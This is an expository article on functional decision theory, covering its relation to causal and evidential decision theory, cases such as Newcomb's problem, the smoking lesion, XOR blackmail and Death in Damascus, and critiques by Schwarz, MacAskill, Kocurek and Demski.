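# Functional decision theory: Yudkowsky and Soares's rule for choosing, and the dispute over it

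## The dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, and how FDT entered it

Under functional decision theory (FDT), a rational agent should choose the output of her decision function that has the best expected result, counting everything that depends on that output. Her decision function is the mathematical function that her reasoning computes, which takes beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. A good predictor of the agent, or a copy of her, may compute the same function somewhere else, and most of what distinguishes FDT comes from taking that possibility into account. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the theory in 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein argued for it in "Cheating Death in Damascus", which the *Journal of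 Philosophy* published in 2020.

FDT entered a dispute, then about forty years old, between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange between Soares and a commenter, summarizes EDT as "choose the most auspicious action" and CDT as "choose the action that has the best effects". The two theories nearly always agree in everyday choices. The dispute is about unusual cases in which an act is a sign of something good that it does not help cause.

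### Expected utility, weighed in two ways

Under EDT, CDT and FDT alike, the agent maximises expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a one in ten chance of $500 has an expected value of $50. (Writers on FDT mostly state utilities in dollars and assume that the agent values every dollar equally.)

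The hard part is deciding which probabilities to use. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book gave the subject much of its modern form, had the agent assign probabilities to states of the world and use the same ones for every act. This works when the states are independent of the act. It fails for a student who is deciding whether to revise for an exam and lists two states, passing and failing. In either state, she would rather not have done the work, so if both options get the same probabilities, not revising comes out better whatever those probabilities are. That conclusion is silly, because she is much more likely to pass if she revises.

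Richard Jeffrey's repair was to weigh each outcome by its probability given the act. Titelbaum, in the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, counts this as an improvement on Savage, since the theory now covers states and acts that are probabilistically dependent on each other. The result is EDT: choose the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on its being performed. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the value of an act *a* as a sum over the possible states *s*:

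U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability of the state given the act, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of doing *a* in state *s*. An agent who follows EDT asks how good she should expect the world to be if she learns that she has done *a*. She needs only her probabilities and utilities, not a theory of what causes what, and this simplicity is part of EDT's appeal.

Causal decision theorists object that an act can be a symptom of something without causing it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. If she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she *were* to pick up the $1 now, that would not make a stranger appear, and she would just be $99 poorer. Causal theorists say that only what would happen if she picked up the $1 should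 guide her choice. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1981, first published in 1978) accordingly starts from propositions of the form "If I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen".

So CDT has the agent choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Soares and Levinstein write it with an operator that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal graphs:

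U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

To compute P(s | do(a)), the agent sets the variable for her act to *a*, updates whatever the act causally affects, and leaves everything else as it was. Pearl calls this an intervention. The student's exam result is an effect of her revising, so she should revise under both CDT and EDT. The formulas differ only where something correlates with the act without being an effect of it, typically because of a predictor or a copy. Philosophers call such cases Newcomblike problems, after Newcomb's problem, the first of them.

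### Newcomb's problem

Nozick (1969) introduced the puzzle in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, with a being who has often predicted your choices and has never, so far as you know, been wrong. In Soares and Levinstein's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-box") or only box B ("one-box"). The predictor put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. She has since left, and the contents of box B are already fixed.

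An agent who follows EDT calculates the expected payoff of each act conditional on her choosing it. Given that she one-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box. With these prizes, she would do so whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

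An agent who follows CDT reasons that her choice does not affect the contents of box B. She therefore assigns the same probability, *p*, to the box being full whichever act she considers. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she takes both boxes whatever the value of *p*.

The same reasoning can be put as a dominance argument, which needs no probabilities. One act dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better, with the rest of the world held fixed. Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if box B is full, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is empty. A friend who could see into box B would want the agent to take both boxes, whatever it contained.

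However, the student who talked herself out of revising also used a dominance argument, and both sides must explain why hers was bad. The causal theorist says she held fixed an exam result that revising would have affected, whereas taking box A does not affect the contents of box B. The evidential theorist says she held fixed something that was probabilistically dependent on her act, and that the agent who two-boxes makes the same mistake. Both explanations are coherent, so dominance cannot settle the matter alone. To apply it, one must first decide what counts as "the rest of the world", and the two sides disagree about that.

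One-boxers also argue, more bluntly, that they tend to leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. David Lewis replied for the two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that by the time they chose, there was no million for them to have, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

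### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem supports the other theory. In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people like smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time, while people without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer $1,000,000. She must decide whether to smoke, but she can't tell whether she has the lesion.

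On the usual reading, EDT implies that she should refrain, since smokers mostly die and abstainers mostly live, and she would rather learn that she is an abstainer. Most people think this is a mistake, because abstaining would not protect her. Lewis called this kind of reasoning "managing the news". Under CDT she should smoke, because her chance of cancer is the same either way and smoking adds $1,000.

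Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. If the lesion works by giving people a taste for smoking, the agent can notice whether she has that taste (the "tickle"). Once she has taken it into account, lighting up is no additional evidence of a lesion, so EDT permits her to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They note that the problem requires an agent who does not know her own desires and who lives among people who decide differently from her, since a population of EDT agents who all refrained would show no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They call the problem badly confused, suggest that philosophers drop it, and discuss it only for its place in the history.

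Gibbard and Harper gave the smoking lesion its place in the dispute by noticing that it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The lesion corresponds to the disposition to two-box, cancer to the empty box, and smoking to taking both boxes. The figures are also the same. On the simplest model, where exactly the people with the lesion smoke, refraining has an evidential value of $990,000 and smoking one of $11,000. In both problems, a common cause lies behind the act and the thing the agent cares about, and the act has no causal effect on that thing. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent agent must either one-box and refrain, as EDT recommends, or two-box and smoke, as CDT recommends, and they chose the second option.

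Many people would like to one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. FDT's first attraction is that it recommends both choices by a single rule. According to FDT, the two problems differ because the predictor's forecast depends on the output of the agent's decision function and the cancer does not. Neither a table of probabilities nor a causal graph shows this difference. The main technical question about the theory is whether that dependence is a real relation and whether anyone can define it.

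### Two papers, one rejection

"Cheating Death in Damascus" came out before the longer "Functional Decision Theory" but grew out of work on it. MIRI announced the shorter paper in March 2017 (*New paper*), and Soares and Levinstein took it to the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle that May. MIRI (2017) announced "Functional Decision Theory", by Yudkowsky and Soares, on 22 October, and it went up on arXiv that month. According to the October announcement, also headed "New paper", Yudkowsky and Soares had shortened the long paper after several rounds of comments from philosophers, and "Cheating Death in Damascus" grew out of the material they cut. The *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version of the shorter paper by the time of MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019), and published it in May 2020 with Levinstein as first author.

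The long paper fared worse. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed it for an unnamed journal and later published much of his report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says he recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong, but he says he did not base his recommendation on that, since he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads. He considered whether the paper made a significant point, was clear, placed itself correctly in the literature and supported its main claims with coherent arguments, and he judged that it met only the first criterion.

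Schwarz's main complaint about clarity was that Yudkowsky and Soares slide between two questions. In much of the paper the agent seems to ask what would happen if she performed a certain act, but elsewhere she asks what would happen if FDT recommended it. If they mean the first, he pointed out, FDT is a special case of CDT, as Gibbard, Harper and others conceive it, rather than an alternative to it, with an unusual view about which "if I were to" sentences are true. He also objected that they never mention Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" or David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, both of which closely resemble FDT and start from similar cases. In discussing CDT, he thought, they relied on Pearl's fairly sketchy version and ignored most of the detailed ones.

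The October 2017 text does have these omissions, but it lists a later article by Gauthier among FDT's forerunners, along with work by Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and Gary Drescher. Spohn had argued that causal decision theorists should one-box. Meacham had examined agents who act as they would earlier have wanted to commit themselves to acting, and Drescher had devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. FDT's closest predecessors are two informal theories from MIRI's own circle, Yudkowsky's "timeless" decision theory and Wei Dai's "updateless" decision theory. MIRI describes FDT as an umbrella for ideas of this kind, and as easier to explain than Dai's theory, with fewer philosophical commitments.

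Both papers introduce FDT to philosophers by relating it to causal decision theory (CDT). Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT "a cousin of CDT". They cite a remark by James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, that rival decision theories agree about how to value prospects and disagree only about the standpoint from which to assess an act, and they say FDT is another such standpoint. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as CDT with a wider notion of what depends on a choice.

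The two papers lead with different evidence. Soares and Levinstein accept that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to count for either side, and in the revised manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* they write that the case "cannot be counted as dispositive". So they argue from other problems on which they expect readers to agree, mostly variants of an old story about a man who tries to flee from Death. They also replace the smoking lesion with a blackmail case in which the tickle defence does not help. This is a sensible way to introduce a new theory, and probably better than asking two-boxers to change their minds about the problem they have thought about most.

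The argument that both theories need replacing depends on the verdicts being uncontested, and Levinstein and Soares, or their referees, seem to have had second thoughts about that. In the 2017 abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, EDT and CDT face "fatal counterexamples", but in the abstract published in 2020 they only "face counterexamples". The softer wording is more accurate. Some philosophers outside MIRI agree that both theories need replacing. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that Newcomb cases support CDT and that examples from Arif Ahmed, the best-known living defender of EDT, support EDT. He proposes a new account to get all of them right. Schwarz, however, knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he would call problematic, and he suspects that Ahmed would say the same of EDT.

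## Subjunctive dependence, the FDT rule, and whether they are well defined

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, although they may differ in design and neither affects the other. Subjunctive dependence also ties Newcomb's predictor, but not the smoking lesion, to the agent's decision function.

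Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, her note depends on the display causally. It also depends on the display subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. But if her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not subjunctively dependent, because the Tokyo calculator would still have been pink if she had bought a green one.

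Yudkowsky and Soares argue that ordinary causation doesn't explain why calculators agree. All calculators on Earth share some history, but humans and aliens could discover arithmetic independently, and their calculators would still agree. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what functions are or whether functions exist apart from the machines that compute them.

### The rule

The simplest decision problem of this kind is the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason the same way.

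A CDT agent reasons that she can't affect her twin's choice and that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent asks what the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude. If it favours cooperating, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000; if it favours defecting, both defect and she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. An EDT agent would also cooperate, because her cooperating is evidence that her twin will too.

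David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The predictor's accurate model of the agent is something like a twin, though the predictor herself is not a copy of the agent. An imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it.

To state the rule formally, let V be the utility of the outcome and E its expected value. P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph of what depends on what, and x for her observations. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the two theories then look like this:

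CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(Act = *a*), x)

FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*))

A CDT agent intervenes on her physical act in a causal graph. An FDT agent's graph also has variables for the outputs of mathematical functions, and she intervenes on the output of her own decision function. She holds the rest of the world fixed but lets everything downstream of that output change, including her act, her twin's act and any forecast that someone made by modelling her.

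The two agents also handle observations differently. A CDT agent conditions her probabilities on what she sees. An FDT agent leaves her probabilities alone and sets a different variable, the one for her function's output given that observation. (The variable's name contains P and G, so her model refers to itself. This is harmless. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves, and she can have a variable for the output without knowing its value.)

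In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent first hypothetically sets her function's output to "one-box", which gives a 0.99 probability that box B is full. She then sets the output to "two-box", which gives a probability of 0.01. Her expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she takes one box. An EDT agent gets the same figures, though the paper once misprints her $990,000 as $999,000.

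After working this out, the FDT agent is 99% sure that box B is full. She still takes only box B, because to evaluate two-boxing she has to set her function's output to "two-box", and in that hypothetical the box is almost certainly empty. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her choice changing while a good forecast of it stays the same, but she does not believe that her choice affects the past.

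The smoking lesion needs a different graph. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that people with the lesion value smoking and people without it slightly dislike it, so the two groups base their decisions on different preferences. The agent can't tell which group she belongs to. Let *p* be her probability of having the lesion. If she sets the output for people who value smoking to "smoke", her expected utility rises by *p* × $1,000 and *p* doesn't change, so she smokes. The lesion helps determine which calculation she performs, but the result of that calculation doesn't affect whether she has the lesion.

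### What FDT takes from timeless and updateless decision theory

The idea of intervening on a computation is older than FDT. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) represented a decision as the output of an abstract computation in a network that can also contain other computations correlated with it. In the blog post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he advised choosing as though one controlled that output everywhere, including in simulations. The wiki entry *Timeless Decision Theory* on the web forum LessWrong describes the theory as replaced by FDT.

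Updateless decision theory came from the same forum. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which must produce an output given its own source code and a record of its memories and sensory data. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find two ideas in Dai's theory. The first, which is Yudkowsky's, is that the agent should vary the logical output of her algorithm and not just her physical act. The second is that she should choose a policy, a mapping from every possible observation to an action, using her prior, the probabilities she has before making any of the observations in the problem. She then takes the action that the best policy assigns to what she has observed.

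This still lets an agent act on evidence. William MacAskill objected in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that an agent who went by her prior would have to choose an avocado sandwich if she had expected to prefer avocado, even after finding that she prefers hummus. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied in the comments that "choose whichever you turn out to like" is also a policy, and that even by her prior it beats "always choose avocado".

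Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects policies. They present the version that selects acts because it is simpler, and as far as they can tell the two differ only in some multi-agent problems.

### Supposing that a function has a different output

If a function returns "one-box" for a certain input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336 in every possible world. At least one of the FDT agent's hypotheticals, such as the one in which the function returns "two-box" for that input, therefore starts from a mathematical falsehood. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and they disagree about how to evaluate one.

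Yudkowsky and Soares want an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and returns the agent's probabilities supposing that sentence is true. They don't know how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has a correct graph of what depends on what. CDT also needs a graph, but Pearl explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has done this for subjunctive dependence, and they call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

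Schwarz worried that such an account may not be available. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and then reject the supposition. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that reasoning, if FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing would imply that box B is empty, but also that it holds a million dollars, or a round square.

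Soares and Fallenstein had already run into this problem in a formal version of updateless decision theory. Their procedure starts with the best outcome and searches for a proof that some policy leads to it. Suppose it evaluates a program that always returns "Low", when "High" is the best choice and "Medium" the second best. It can prove that the program does not return "Medium". From that it can prove that if the program returned "Medium", the best outcome would follow, so it may wrongly select "Medium". This error cannot arise when the procedure evaluates itself, because a proof that it rejects a policy would make it select that policy, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. But the procedure must also determine whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general, and it works poorly when outcomes involve chance.

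Schwarz also worries about the agent's probabilities. When she supposes that her function has a different output, she presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that the supposition is false. She is then certain of claims that contradict each other, which the laws of probability forbid.

If Schwarz is right, FDT also loses the support of a representation theorem proved by Joyce. The theorem shows that if an agent's preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions, she can be described as maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares say it covers FDT as well as CDT because it leaves open how she should evaluate "what if" questions. Schwarz points out that it requires suppositions to leave her probabilities coherent, and requires her to evaluate an act by supposing that she performs it. FDT can violate the second requirement. In some blackmail problems, an FDT agent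 who supposes that her function recommends refusing should conclude that she would probably never have received the threat, and so would not have refused anything. Schwarz's objection looks correct, but it weakens the case for FDT only to a limited extent, since he thinks a decision theory can do without a representation theorem.

He also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different output for this decision problem may hold fixed its outputs for the countless others. If those outputs change too, she might have to choose an act in this problem because acting differently in another would benefit her.

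Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may well be impossible for the conjecture to be false, and ordinary people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. These examples help with an agent who has not yet worked out what she will do, but less with one who is already sure of her function's output and still has to imagine a different one.

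Demski thinks that logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims without being certain of all their consequences, largely answers the charge of incoherence, but so far it has only yielded conditionals closer in spirit to EDT. He says the problem of defining these counterfactuals would seem damning if a rival theory could avoid it, but he doubts any can. He argues that if the physical world is a mathematical structure, even CDT's counterfactuals are about mathematics. Schwarz sees no such difficulty for CDT. When a two-boxer considers what would happen if she took one box, she imagines her decision function outputting one-boxing, and he sees nothing impossible in that.

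### Whatever algorithm she has

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, makes a similar point on FDT's behalf, although he is a causal decision theorist. The phrase "my decision algorithm" is ambiguous. It can refer to the particular function the agent runs, which could not have had a different output, or to whatever algorithm she has. She has a different algorithm in some possible worlds, so the second reading doesn't require her to suppose anything impossible. He thinks the second reading is also the right one for most people, since they don't know which function describes their own decision-making. Schwarz had already wondered why an FDT agent does not simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act.

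Yudkowsky and Soares had considered and rejected a variant in which the agent imagines running a different function. She would also have to imagine everyone who predicts her actual function making the forecast that fits the new one, and they thought this brought the impossibility back. This objection seems hasty for Newcomb's predictor, who studies the agent herself and so would have studied the different function if she ran one. The objection is stronger in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because if one twin ran a different function, the other might still run the old one. Kocurek argues that his reading preserves FDT's answers to Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus, but he doesn't discuss twins. For the twins to cooperate, the agent would probably have to imagine a change in whatever made them alike.

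His solution also fails for an agent who is certain that she would run the same function whatever its output. A person might become certain of this after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or by becoming completely convinced of one decision theory. An AI that can read its own source code is more likely to have this certainty.

For such agents, Kocurek points to existing accounts of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds to the usual semantics, and others put mathematical facts into causal models. On his own account, developed partly with Ethan Jerzak, supposing an impossibility means reinterpreting the words that express it. The agent's "not" may then behave oddly within the supposition, but the "not" in the theorist's statement of the probability axioms keeps its normal meaning, so the axioms still hold. This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't give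 the agent a way to know which counterpossibles are true. Kocurek concedes that their truth depends on which reinterpretations are reasonable in the context, and that the problem "lingers".

### When do two processes run the same algorithm?

Even with a theory of counterpossibles, an FDT agent would need to know which parts of the world depend on her function. MacAskill doubts that most predictors depend on it. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, or might rely on the agent's past choices. Such a predictor doesn't run the agent's algorithm or anything like it, so FDT would seem to recommend two-boxing in the great majority of Newcomb problems. He thinks this removes much of the reason for wanting FDT.

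In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein allow that Death may know nothing about how the agent reasons and simply look up her location in an appointment book. They still count the entry as dependent on her decision function, provided that she thinks the book is reliable. They see no such dependence in a version of Newcomb's problem where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, the agent is blue-eyed, and she knows the predictor looks only at eye colour. FDT therefore recommends two-boxing. Reliability can't be the whole test, since the eye-colour prediction is reliable too. The difference seems to be that the book lists Damascus because her decision procedure outputs staying there, whereas the eye-colour prediction would be the same whatever she decided. Soares and Levinstein admit that they need a general theory of when a prediction depends on an algorithm.

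The eye-colour case also weakens MacAskill's objection. An agent who knows her eye colour and the predictor's method learns nothing about box B from her own choice, so an EDT agent would take both boxes too. Blue-eyed agents who take only box B get nothing, and few people would want a theory that recommends that choice to them. The same goes for a Scot who knows that the predictor looks only at nationality. A predictor who relies on the agent's past choices is a harder case, because those choices may have come from the same function with other inputs, and the definition of subjunctive dependence does not specify whether they should change along with the present one.

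MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice would change too abruptly to be plausible. Suppose a condition like the smoking lesion makes people one-box and also, by some mindless process, causes money to appear in box B. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose that a person instead inspects the condition and puts the money in if it will make the agent one-box. FDT would presumably recommend one-boxing. A series of increasingly sophisticated processes connects the two cases, and a tiny physical change somewhere in that series must reverse the advice.

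Demski replies that every expected utility theory has reversals like this, since an act worth 0.999 loses to an act worth 1 until some small change puts it ahead. That is true, but in his example the two acts are almost equally good when the advice changes. If dependence is all or nothing, the value of one-boxing in MacAskill's series could jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars at a single step. The jump disappears if dependence comes in degrees, as Demski suggests elsewhere in his reply. For example, perhaps a tenth of Scots two-box partly because of a fairy tale they grew up with. If one of them had chosen differently, others in that tenth might have too, but probably too few to change the predictor's forecast.

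MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign where ours doesn't and omits it where ours does. If the sign means "negative" there, the calculator computes the negative of each answer. If it means "positive", the calculator computes exactly what ours does in a different notation. Both descriptions fit the calculator's physical workings. On a permissive enough view of computation, some part of the US economy might happen to count as running the agent's algorithm, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

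In Newcomb's problem, notation probably matters less than this suggests. The agent cares whether there is money in the box, and a predictor who misread her own simulation would not be right 99% of the time. The economy example is more troublesome. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must rule it out. He adds that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs facts about which computations are running, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. This gives people other than FDT's defenders a reason to work on the problem, but doesn't solve it.

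MacAskill concludes that FDT is more "a promissory note" than a theory. Demski partly accepts this description. Like MIRI, he treats FDT as an umbrella term, and he says its vagueness was "partly by design". This defence is fair for a research programme but weaker for a theory that Yudkowsky and Soares say outperforms its rivals, because readers can check that claim only where the dependencies are clear.

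They are much less clear in an example that Yudkowsky and Soares offer as closer to real life. An agent can pay $1,000 to vote, and she receives $1,000,000 if she and nine others all vote. If all ten follow CDT and know this about each other, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that none will vote unless they are already convinced that the rest will. FDT agents vote, because each knows that the others will reason as she does. This overstates the contrast, because a CDT agent doesn't need to be convinced. Voting is worth the money to her if she thinks there is more than a one in a thousand chance that the other nine will all vote.

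The FDT agent's confidence is justified if the other nine are copies of her in the same situation. But real voters have different beliefs and memories, and the formula sets the function's output for only one exact combination of probabilities, graph and observations. Each voter therefore has her own variable to set, and her graph must specify how strongly it is tied to the other nine voters' variables. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms for such cases, and leaves developing one to future work.

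## The case against both rivals in "Cheating Death in Damascus"

Soares and Levinstein argue from cases in which they think it is clear what depends on what, so they can put off giving a theory of similarity. Most of these cases involve a perfect or nearly perfect predictor. One case is meant to refute EDT, and the others are meant to refute CDT.

### XOR blackmail

The case against EDT is XOR blackmail. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.) An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He also forecasts what the agent would do if she received a letter from him asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of the following is true:

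- she has no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter;
- she has termites, and she will not pay when she gets the letter.

The letter tells her all this. Suppose it arrives. An EDT agent reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. So she pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying does nothing about termites. (Yudkowsky, in the LessWrong entry *termite dilemma*, objects that this is not blackmail in the usual sense. The predictor didn't put the termites there, and he isn't threatening to do anything.)

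An FDT agent also refuses. The output of her decision function affects whether she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites. If T is the probability of termites, Soares and Levinstein calculate:

U(pay) = −1,001,000 × T − 1,000 × (1 − T)

U(refuse) = −1,000,000 × T

Refusing is $1,000 better whatever T is. This slightly overstates the difference, because the first line subtracts $1,000 even when no letter arrives. If the predictor is accurate, an agent who would pay gets the letter only when she has no termites, so her willingness to pay costs her $1,000 only then. For example, if one house in ten has termites, agents who would pay lose $100,900 on average and agents who would refuse lose $100,000, so refusing is still better. An FDT agent who gets the letter and refuses can be almost certain that she has termites, but if she had been willing to pay, she would still have had termites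 and would not have received the letter.

The tickle defence doesn't work here, because termites, unlike the smoking lesion, don't affect anyone's desires. The correlation comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters, and if the letter is true, the agent can't both pay and have termites, however well she knows herself. The defence might partly work if the predictor were fallible and based its predictions on a trait that the agent could observe in herself. She could then infer from the trait and the letter whether she had termites, and paying would give her no further evidence. But EDT would still recommend paying to everyone without that unusual self-knowledge.

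### EDT's defenders, and a better case against it

In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) argues that people make better decisions by considering what their decisions reveal rather than what they cause. An evidential theorist can add that, among people who receive the termite letter, those who pay are far better off than those who refuse. This is true, but among all homeowners, those who would pay have termites just as often and sometimes lose $1,000 as well. So the evidential theorist needs a reason to count only the people who got a letter.

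Ahmed also answers Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". He reserves that description for a theory that would have people manipulate their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes them think everything is fine, and EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Levinstein returned to the subject with Yoaav Isaacs in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024). They accept Ahmed's point but think EDT still mismanages the news. They argue that Newcomb's problem is the wrong case to show this, because FDT also recommends one-boxing and doesn't manage the news, so one-boxing can't be ostrich-like in itself.

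"Cheating Death in Damascus" describes a different case. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is 90% likely to be green after heads and 90% likely to be red after tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. John knows that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he is now looking at a red light.

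If John doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he does pay, the two lights must be either red and red or green and red. If they are red and red, only the first light is informative, so the probability is 0.9. If they are green and red, they cancel each other out and the probability is 0.5. He doesn't know which round he is in, so paying leaves him with a probability between the two. An EDT agent therefore pays, although the dollar buys only a less informative signal. CDT and FDT agents keep the dollar.

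Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports the same charge, but less strongly, because their own case needs no exotic predictor, only a man who knows he is consistent. Their case does need an assumption about evidence, though. Some philosophers hold that when John sees red *now*, he learns only that he sees red at least once, and on that view paying doesn't improve his outlook. An evidential theorist could adopt that view, but it has odd consequences. If each signal were a series of flashes that always included both colours, John would learn nothing about the coin from the flashes, even if one series was mostly green and the other mostly red. The theorist could instead allow only acts that an agent would still favour once sure of performing them. That rule would probably stop John from paying, but in some problems it rules out every act.

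### Death in Damascus

The cases against CDT start from a story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo. Death is waiting there, because the appointment in Death's book was for Aleppo all along. In Soares and Levinstein's version, the agent values her life at $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. Death, a perfect predictor, decided yesterday which city to visit, and he tells her today that he is coming for her tomorrow.

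A CDT agent can't affect where Death goes, but her own plans are evidence about it. If she is 90% sure that she will stay in Damascus, she is also 90% sure that Death will be there. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899, so she starts to favour fleeing. But as she becomes more confident that she will flee, she also comes to expect Death in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better.

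Joyce argues that she shouldn't act on the first calculation, because its result is free evidence about what she will do, and so about where Death is. She should use it to revise her probabilities, then recalculate, until there is nothing more to learn. If *q* is her probability of staying, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − *q*) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × *q* − $1. These are equal when *q* is 0.5005. At that point she is indifferent, and Joyce permits her to go to either city. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar model, thinks that CDT then tells her only what to believe, not what to do.

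An FDT agent stays. If she sets the output of her decision function to "flee", Death is in Aleppo and she pays $1 and still dies, whereas if she sets it to "stay", she dies without paying anything.

The drawback of Joyce's answer is that a CDT agent may spend a dollar on a journey to a city where she knows she will die. The blog post *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* adds that her expectations are badly wrong. At equilibrium, she values each option at $499.50, but she always dies and loses about 50 cents on average. The post tries to reach FDT's answer from Joyce's method by having the agent choose only a probability of fleeing, *x*. An outside random process, which Death can foresee, then determines whether she flees. Death will find her whatever *x* is, so the option is worth −*x* dollars and she should choose zero. But this reasoning lets her beliefs about where Death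 went vary with the option she is considering, and a causal theorist would reject that step.

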